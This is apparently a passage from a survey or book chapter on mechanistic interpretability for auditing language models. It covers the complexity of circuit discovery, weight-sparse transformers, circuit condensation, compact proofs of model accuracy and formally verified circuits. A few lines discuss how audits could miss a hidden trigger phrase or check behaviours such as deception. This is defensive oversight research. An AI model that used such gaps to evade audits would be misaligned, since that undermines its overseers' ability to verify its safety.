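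*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) showed that the difficulty of finding the fewest input values that are enough to fix a model's decision depends on the type of model. For a single artificial neuron, one can rank the inputs by importance and check the top few. For a multilayer perceptron, the problem is as hard as the global circuit problem. For a decision tree, finding the smallest set is still NP-complete, even though people can read the tree as a flowchart.

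Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies how hard it is to prove that an input to a system is unnecessary. This work also concerns a system's inputs and not its internal parts. Keeping every input needs no justification, since together they determine the system's decision, but dropping one requires a proof that no two cases that differ only in that input call for different decisions. Simas proves that checking even a single deletion is coNP-complete for systems described by a compact circuit. One counterexample refutes the deletion, but no known method quickly confirms in every case that there isn't one.

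The size of an explanation can depend on the range of inputs it must cover, as an example with a digit classifier shows. The classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test images, but reproducing them on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, took 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that the classifier treats differently but the 11-block version cannot distinguish. Most of the possible inputs look nothing like a digit, so 11 blocks may be enough for ordinary use. But they would not support a claim about every input, including those an attacker might choose.

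Simas did not have to test 4.3 billion inputs one by one because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions that each receive a single decision. To test a deletion, software looks for two regions with different decisions that overlap on all the remaining blocks. Structure can therefore make a check feasible that would be infeasible for an arbitrary system, but someone has to find and confirm that structure first.

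Worst-case hardness means that no fast method works on every network, but trained language models may not be among the hard cases. Programs called SAT solvers handle many large instances of NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the local circuit problem into a form these programs can use. They also acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far points the other way. Their proofs cover circuits that reproduce an output exactly, and they leave approximate circuits to future work.

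An auditor does not need the smallest circuit, only one that is small enough to check and passes the relevant tests. The hardness results matter more for comparisons of size, because a published size is only an upper limit on the smallest circuit, and a weak search can make a model look more complicated than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC and compared the copying circuits each method found in the larger Pythia models. EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%.

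## Training models to have smaller circuits

Better search methods can find smaller circuits, but researchers have to change the model to get one smaller than the smallest it already contains. If training leads a model to carry out a behaviour with a dozen connections, an explanation that lists them can be both short and accurate. However, that explanation may apply only to models built or altered to be easy to explain.

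### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights, the strengths of the connections between parts, to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had just a few connections, so the model could not easily spread a concept over many neurons the way ordinary models do.

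To extract circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. They gave every node in the model an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the model's internal state. Switching a node off fixes its value at its average (mean ablation). For each task, the researchers trained the switches to keep both the errors and the number of active nodes low. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the nodes that remain on.

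In one comparison, a sparse model and a dense one (a model whose weights are nearly all nonzero) predicted ordinary code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges at any given level of accuracy on the tasks. Ablating only a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### The quote and bracket circuits

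One of these circuits decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer reads the token that opened the string. One neuron produces a "quote detector" signal, which is positive for either kind of mark. Another produces a "quote type" signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
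2. In a later layer, an attention head working at the end of the string uses the detector signal to find the opening mark and copies the type signal from it. A positive value leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative value leads it to write a single one.

Even this description simplifies a little, because it treats the query, the signal that determines what the last token attends to, as constant. Fixing the query at a constant value on all training text raised the model's loss by about 18% as much as removing it did, so the query does vary slightly.

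The bracket-counting circuit, which let Gao and colleagues predict the failure on long lists, decides whether to end a row of a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal, and a second head checks whether the average passes a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at every open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07:

| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes |
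|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One (correct) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

These numbers are made up, but the full sparse model fails in both ways, and Gao and colleagues predicted the stray-bracket failure from the circuit too. Successful predictions like these are better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers tested the explanation on the whole model, with prompts unlike those they used to find the circuit.

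Each circuit describes what its parts do on one task. The four main components of the quote circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. Some of these edges probably matter on other text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far one can explain a sparse model without choosing a task first. They ablated single weights from MLP layers and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao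 and colleagues' models and for about 10% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no short rule that reliably passes. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A short circuit can also misdescribe the sparse model it comes from. Drori (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, 2026) trained small weight-sparse models and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same sentence about Rita. With about 30 nodes left on, the pruned model was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version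 of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore produce a mechanism that the full model almost certainly doesn't use, just by selecting which nodes to switch off.

Pruning can also misrepresent the full model on sensible tasks. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every prompt used for pruning named one male and one female character, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first character's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both characters had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first character. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts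 because they used only the opposite-gender rule.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The experiments also used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. Drori suspects mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have had around 100 nodes. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the discarded nodes to ablate. This would expose a circuit that works only because the ablated parts happen to cancel out.

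### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fast when they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form blocks. One common chip, the H100, does about 16 times as many operations per second on blocks as on scattered numbers. Gao and colleagues think that better software could close some of the gap but never all of it, and that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In a comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" of making sure that interactions between parts are sparse.

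Making a model sparser, by setting more of its weights to zero, shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable if the total number of weights stays the same. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable. Researchers have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable, and Barez and colleagues still listed this limit as a challenge in November 2026. Even if researchers overcome it, Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large circuits, because the circuits' nodes are so small.

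### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Several groups have looked for less demanding ways to get small circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons and leaves the weights unconstrained. In its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. The researchers extracted circuits for 15 predictions, and 14 of these reached 95% faithfulness within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. But when the researchers switched off those 11, "eat" kept about 20% of its probability, so part of the mechanism lay outside them. The smaller circuits also required a wider model, since a dense model with MLP layers an eighth as wide predicted text equally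 well.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes a way to make an existing model's attention sparse. Training penalizes every attention connection between tokens while keeping the model's loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with only slightly higher loss. Circuits for individual tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Attribution graphs also became easier to read, because so few heads contributed to each edge that researchers could identify them. The method leaves the MLP layers as dense as before.

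A third approach rewrites the weights of an existing model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. Yan, Huang and colleagues replaced a single matrix in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The approximation errors in GPT-2 small added up, so they had to retrain the nonzero values to correct for them. The retrained model predicted text as well as one they had trained from scratch to be sparse, and it needed less than 1% as much training text.

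Yan and colleagues also found that ablating that second model's circuits for IOI and the docstring task did little harm to performance or even improved it, so the circuits were not necessary. This problem may not apply to Gao and colleagues' models, which are far sparser. About a third of the weights in Yan and colleagues' model were nonzero.

### Bridges to existing models

Weight-sparse models might help to explain the models people use, even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with bridges, which translate activity in one model into activity in the other before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

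An auditor could then change something they understand in the sparse model and see whether the translated change has the expected effect on the dense one. In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for quote type to indicate single quotes, then translated the change to a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change, meant to make a line ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

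These tests show that the dense model represents the kind of quotation mark in a place the bridge can find, but not that it uses the same nine connections. Replacement models have the same weakness. Each test also changed only one node, and the models were small. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest saving computation by training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. The auditor would then have to show that the narrow set of prompts covers the cases that matter.

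### Circuit Condensation

The method in *Circuit Condensation*, published by Senthil Kumar in August 2026, also starts from an existing model, but it concentrates one behaviour at a time. It adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, while the original weights stay fixed. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Rank:** Software uses EAP-IG to estimate how much each remaining edge matters to the behaviour.
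2. **Prune:** It removes the lowest-ranked 30% of edges.
3. **Retrain:** It trains the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the pruned model's predictions match the original's.
4. **Accept or restore:** It accepts the cut if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points of the original and the adapted model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts other text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

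The third step trains the adapter on the original model's predictions instead of the right answers. If the adapter were trained only on the right answers, it could relearn the task through the remaining edges, and the circuit would no longer describe the original computation. Matching predictions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Senthil Kumar tested the method on four tasks in eight models, from GPT-2 small to the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. In 30 of the 32 settings, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model at comparable accuracy, and on average it was 8.1 times smaller. The average reduction was about 18-fold for both IOI and copying repeated words, fivefold for subject-verb agreement and less than threefold for docstrings. Without the retraining step, the procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 settings, so the reduction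 comes mainly from changing the model rather than from a better search for circuits.

Each node is a whole attention head or MLP block, and neither the circuit nor its edge count shows what happens inside it. The edge count also leaves out the adapter. For IOI in Gemma-3-1B, a typical condensed circuit has 12 edges, while the adapter that makes it work has 13 million parameters.

### Testing every subset

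If a circuit is very small, a computer can run the model with every subset of the circuit's edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, but one with 400 edges has about 10¹²⁰, which is too many to test.

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had no more than 13 edges, and testing every subset of edges in each took only 5,952 runs in total. Eleven were exactly minimal, meaning no smaller subset kept the required accuracy. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Among the unmodified models' circuits for the same 19 cases, the smallest had 68 edges, far too many for this test.

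Whether a circuit is exactly minimal depends on the test conditions. Senthil Kumar tested each circuit on 200 prompts using resample ablation, and a subset that fails in this test might pass under other conditions.

A minimal circuit can still leave out a second route to the answer. To check for one, Senthil Kumar removed the whole circuit from the adapted model and kept the rest. Accuracy on IOI fell from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. The adapted model therefore had no working backup outside the circuit on these prompts. Wang and colleagues could not run the full completeness test on their circuit, but for a 13-edge circuit it would take another 8,192 comparisons, which is also feasible.

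Small size also makes it practical to test every pair of edges. Each of 48 circuits, including those with only three edges, had some pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. A reader who understood each edge separately would therefore make wrong predictions about removing some pairs.

### Whether the explanation still describes the original model

The main objection to this approach is that the auditor wanted to know about the original model, but the condensed circuit is an exact, well-tested account of a model retrained to fit it.

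Senthil Kumar offers evidence that the two models remain close. In the median run, the condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts. The circuit also mostly uses edges that already mattered in the original model. In the median setting, the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model contained 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% expected by chance.

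A 96.5% match is far too low to rule out a failure that happens once in 1,000 prompts. The predictions are also closer to the adapted model's than to the original's, with median distances of 0.088 and 0.215, where 0 is a perfect match. The edges are the same, but the adapter has changed the components they connect, so they may carry different information.

The circuits can also help predict the original model's mistakes. A circuit's margin between the right answer and the alternatives should be small, or negative, on prompts the original model gets wrong. For 11 settings with enough errors, Senthil Kumar measured how often a randomly chosen error had a lower margin than a randomly chosen success. The median across settings was 89.4% for condensed circuits and 64.5% for circuits of the same size from the unmodified model. Chance would give 50%.

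This comparison favours condensation, because it cuts the unmodified model's circuits below the size at which they work. At full size, they scored a median of 98.1%. In four settings the full-size circuit was the entire model, so its perfect score is uninformative, but in the other seven it still scored higher than the condensed circuit. An auditor who wants to predict the original model's errors should therefore use the larger circuit, unless a person has to read it, in which case the condensed one is better.

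The most direct evidence comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, where researchers already know much of the mechanism. Senthil Kumar compared the condensed circuit with an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model. One test was to replace the signal that steers attention away from the repeated name and check whether the answer changed as the published explanation predicts.

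| | Condensed circuit | Circuit from the unmodified model | Whole unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 | 2,041 |
| Heads | 24 | 61 | 144 |
| Heads with a published role | 17 | 25 | 26 |
| Distance from the original's predictions | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Answer changes as predicted | 93.0% | 73.5% | 64.5% |

Condensation gives a cleaner version of the known mechanism, with 7 unexplained heads instead of 36. But it leaves out 9 of the 26 published heads, including 3 of the 8 backup name movers. *Circuit Condensation* therefore describes the result as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

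The last row of the table supports the objection. The published explanation predicts the condensed circuit's response 93% of the time but the original model's only 64.5% of the time, probably because the original has other routes that the intervention doesn't affect. On this test, someone who used the condensed circuit as a guide to controlling the original model would mispredict the result about a third of the time.

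A condensed circuit is therefore a good source of hypotheses about the original model. It can support a contribution claim about the original once an intervention on the original confirms that claim. A coverage claim needs new tests on the original, including tests for backup components, even if the adapted model has been tested exhaustively.

The objection does not apply if the developer deploys the adapted model instead. However, that model's perplexity on a standard collection of text was 9% higher than the original's in the median setting and about 70% higher in the worst. Its accuracy on another language test fell by five to seven percentage points. Each adapter also condenses only the behaviour it was made for. Condensing IOI made its circuit about 16 times smaller but typically left the circuits for the other three tasks the same size. A developer who wanted short explanations of 20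 behaviours would have to condense all 20 in one model, which nobody has yet shown to be possible, or deploy 20 different models.

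## Turning an explanation into a proof

Senthil Kumar could test every subset of a 13-edge circuit, but only on 200 prompts. A proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed using explanations to write such proofs and judging each explanation by the proof it makes possible. They demonstrated this only on tiny models that pick the largest number in a list. Researchers have since tried to extend the idea, but in 2026 they still could not prove a useful bound for a whole language model.

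### Grading an explanation by its proof

The aim is to prove that a model's average accuracy on a stated range of inputs is at least some number b. Running the model on every input and counting the right answers gives the exact accuracy, but takes far too long for most models. Proving b = 0 takes no work but is useless. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than running the model on every input but gives a b nearly as high.

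Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the weights of one particular model. The argument establishes that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this design. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound b by the model's true accuracy.

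A pessimal ablation, as Gross and colleagues call it, sets the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out to whatever values would do the most harm. If the model still gives the right answer, no other values for those parts could have changed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method can grade any causal explanation, however researchers found it.

### The largest of four numbers

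Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

Each model's head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a number four below the largest gets less than 1% as much attention as the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, has little effect.

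Each of these facts removes cases from the proof. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so the model can't fail on a mixed input unless it also fails on some simpler one. To cover the input 12, 50, 31, 7, the proof only has to check inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one of the others, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. Because order hardly matters, the researchers can assume the least favourable order instead of checking each one. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so they call this the cubic proof.

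A shorter, sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that small numbers get little attention. It treats all numbers far enough below the largest as a single worst case, so it doesn't have to check every combination of three. In the model the researchers studied most closely, the required gap was usually between 1 and 5. About 6.9% of inputs have a second number too close to the largest, and the proof counts all of these as wrong.

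The shorter proof finds some worst cases separately, so it can combine assumptions that contradict each other. Suppose one part of the model contributes 10 when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another contributes 0 when it is even and 10 when it is odd. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one contribution into the other before finding the minimum, so that only the variation around the average is minimized separately. In this example, taking the average separately for even and odd numbers gives the correct total of 10.

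The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Inputs not proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 0.08% |
| Cubic | About 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic | About 2²¹ | 0.702 | 29.8% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | About 2²¹ | 0.349 | 65.1% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is 4.6 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is only 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but it lowers the proved accuracy by another 25 points. Leaving out the averaging step saves almost no operations and halves the bound.

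### What the bound guarantees

These figures show a trade-off between length and fidelity, like the one for pruned graphs, but here an auditor can check how much fidelity is lost to compression. The bound of 0.953 is calculated over every input, using the worst possible values for everything left out, so unlike a faithfulness score, it doesn't depend on a choice of ablation or prompts. An auditor can repeat the calculation without understanding how the model works, but does have to trust the general argument and the software. Gross and colleagues left the effects of rounding in computer arithmetic to future work.

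Finding a proof can take much more work than checking it. The obvious way to find the gaps for the sub-cubic proof takes longer than running every input, but once someone has found them, the proof only involves confirming that they work. A developer could therefore do the slow search and give the auditor a short calculation to check.

A bound on average accuracy doesn't identify rare failures. The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved, while the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong, and the proof doesn't separate these mistakes from the right answers it failed to confirm. But it divides the inputs into groups and bounds the accuracy on each, so an auditor could run the model directly on the unproved inputs, using about one-twentieth of the computation needed to run it on every input.

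That remedy stops working as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 20 numbers. Running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. The shortcut is much more useful here, but the remaining 11.6% of inputs are far too many to run.

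Gross and colleagues also tested whether better explanations give better bounds. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat attention scores as if they depended on a single property, roughly the size of the number receiving attention. The bounds were tighter in models where this approximation was more accurate. In the clearest case, the approximation's accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. But across all 102 ways of writing the proof, those that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because they were also more compressed. Tightness is therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when their proofs are about the same length.

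The method also needs an exact definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. An auditor might instead prove a narrower claim, for example that a model never outputs a particular string.

### When errors add up in the worst way

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors can add up to a large worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and each part of the model that an explanation simplifies may change this lead by 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to assume that every error goes against the right answer. If the errors are in fact independent and equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel:

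| Simplified parts | Worst total error | Typical total error | Can a proof guarantee the answer? | Chance that the errors remove the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes | 0% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.4 | No | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 | No | 18% |

The worst possible total grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the typical total grows with its square root. With 16 parts, the model is right about 99% of the time, but the proof can't guarantee that any of its answers is correct.

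Errors grow even faster when parts multiply each other's outputs. In the models of Gross and colleagues, the product of four matrices determines the attention scores. The researchers separated out the structure they understood in each matrix, which left four remainders that looked like noise. They asked how much the product of these remainders could change the difference between two attention scores, on a scale where raising a number by one changes its score by about 7.

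| Method | Largest possible change | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and measure the result | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them, then bound the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Bound each one separately, then multiply the bounds | 43 | 6 |
| Do the same with a cheaper kind of bound | 2,732 | 390 |

The true effect is too small to make the model confuse neighbouring numbers. The last bound allows an error of 390 steps, but the smallest and largest numbers are only 63 steps apart, so it guarantees nothing. A better method lowered the bound to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices. A faster version gave 97, and proofs using it certified an average accuracy of 0.316, compared with 0.675 for proofs using the slower version.

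Gross and colleagues suspect that the errors often cancel for no short reason that a person could understand. If so, some models may be reliable in practice without any compact proof of their reliability.

### What has followed

Researchers next applied compact proofs to other small models, including ones that perform modular addition and operations on mathematical groups. For group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. But someone still had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task.

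*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a general recipe that could remove this bottleneck. It starts from a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs the activity of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof follows the error through the model one layer at a time:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound after 12 layers is 0.1 × (2¹² − 1), or about 410. These are made-up numbers, but they show how a good approximation of each layer can still give a useless bound for the whole model.

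The new error at an MLP layer comes partly from features that act on the same neuron. To keep the calculation short, the recipe uses only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error.

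The researchers then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without one. The method gives useful bounds for single MLP layers, but its bound for the full model is still vacuous.

### Estimating instead of proving

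Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic arguments, which estimate what will typically happen. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), intending it mainly for reasoning about neural networks. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) summarizes the idea as presuming that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. Mathematicians often reason this way about conjectures they can't yet prove.

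Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one prompt in 1,000. With no other information, one would estimate that the model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. If someone then shows that both signals respond to the same trigger phrase, the estimate rises to one in 1,000. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes an estimator that works this way, starting from an assumption of independence and revising its estimate when given known dependencies.

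For the 16 simplified parts, such an estimate would be far more informative than a proof, because it would put the chance of losing the lead at about 1%. But if all 16 errors came from the same source and always pointed in the same direction, the true chance would be 50%. The main weakness of heuristic arguments is that missing a dependence like this can make the estimate wrong, whereas leaving a fact out of a proof can only loosen the bound. For a hidden trigger, the estimate would understate the risk.

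In the toy models, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers of similar size, and the largest change in attention averaged 1.31. This is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the proved bound of 43 is, but it is too low by about four times the usual variation between random draws, so the real remainders were not simply independent noise. The researchers suspect that errors are larger for larger numbers because the largest number then tends to exceed the others by more, which makes noise less harmful during training. An auditor who assumed independence would have missed this pattern.

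It may be possible to find such patterns systematically. Neyman discusses a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For a logic circuit, this would mean that any surprising behaviour has a short argument that explains it. But even if the principle is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the argument, and an auditor could not tell from a low estimate whether an important argument was missing. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wrote that there was no formal framework for checking this kind of reasoning. Until an auditor can check it, a heuristic estimate is more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for ruling them out.

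### Circuits with provable guarantees

A different approach is to prove less about a model but require the proof to hold exactly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits with three kinds of guarantee:

- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's for every input in a small neighbourhood around the chosen examples.
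- **Patching robustness:** the outputs stay close whatever values the omitted parts take, among those they could take on a stated range of inputs.
- **Minimality:** nobody can remove parts of the circuit without breaking the chosen guarantee.

To check the first guarantee, the method joins the model and the circuit into one network that gives both the same input. A program called a verifier then looks for any input in the neighbourhood that makes the two outputs differ by more than the limit. The search for a circuit starts with the whole model and removes a part only if the verifier confirms that the guarantee still holds.

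On four small vision models, they compared this with a search that tested the circuit only on the examples themselves. A filter in the table is a unit that detects one pattern anywhere in an image.

| Task | Parts in the model | Average circuit, tested on examples | Average circuit, proved | Tested circuits that hold across the neighbourhood | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
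| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Photographs in ten classes | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All of the proved circuits hold across the neighbourhood, and they are only slightly larger than the tested ones. The guarantee mostly adds computing time, as the ordinary search takes less than a second. Ordinary circuit evaluation can also miss failures, since most of the tested circuits matched the model on the examples but not on all slightly altered versions of them.

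Guarantees about patching can leave much less room for shortening. For the photograph model, circuits with this guarantee kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, or 91%, so they were hardly smaller than the model itself.

The third guarantee depends on what counts as minimal. Suppose a circuit computes x + r − r. Removing either r term alone changes the answer, so every part looks necessary, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged. A search that removes parts one at a time would miss this. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search won't miss a group of removable parts if adding parts never breaks a working circuit. Under ordinary faithfulness scores, adding parts can break a working circuit. It can't when the circuit has both of the other guarantees, the patching range includes the input range, and the omitted parts can take their possible values in any combination.

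They also found a way to set a lower limit on the size of a working circuit. If removing a small group of parts breaks the model, every working circuit must contain at least one part from that group. Software can collect many such groups and find the smallest set that includes a part from each. No working circuit can be smaller than this set. In some runs on the digit model, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, so it was the smallest possible, even though finding a smallest circuit is hard in general.

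These guarantees cover very little of a model's behaviour. In the robustness experiments, each circuit explains the model's output on only three images and slightly altered versions of them. The largest model has 72 parts, half the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### How far this is from language models

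Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bring verifiers closer to language models by checking one layer at a time, mainly in GPT-2. They examine how far a dictionary can depart from the layer activity it should reproduce when synonyms replace words in a prompt, but they don't verify a circuit. For each layer, they use examples to construct a continuous range of activity. An attack then finds the largest error it can within that range, and a verifier proves an upper limit on the error there.

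Both numbers rise in later layers, so the growing gap reflects a real weakness of the dictionaries and not only a verifier that is too conservative. Ladner and Althoff consider some of the later layers too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. When they retrained a dictionary for layer 6 to do well on this test, the proved limit on its error fell by about 90%. It also used fewer features at a time, 13.9 on average, so its descriptions became shorter as well as more reliable.

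But the features remained unstable. Of the 20 strongest features on the original prompt, there were only two or three that the verifier could guarantee would stay among the strongest when the words changed. The model may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word changed its next-word prediction for 21% of prompts. A dictionary that accurately reproduces an unstable model should have unstable features too. Ladner and Althoff add that even an accurate dictionary may have no feature for an unsafe concept.

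They used AI tools to help write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so writing proofs may become less of a bottleneck than getting useful bounds. To extend their guarantees from single layers to a whole model, they would have to show that everything one layer can output falls within the range verified for the next. For the layer 6 dictionary, the verified range is still about five times too small. An unknown trigger phrase could cause activity outside that range, where the guarantee does not apply.

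## Accepting a safety claim when no person has read the whole explanation

Mathematicians already accept results whose proofs nobody has read in full. They trust a computer to check the steps, and they read only a few parts themselves. To do the same for a neural network, an auditor has to find an equivalent of the parts that mathematicians read.

### Proofs too long to read

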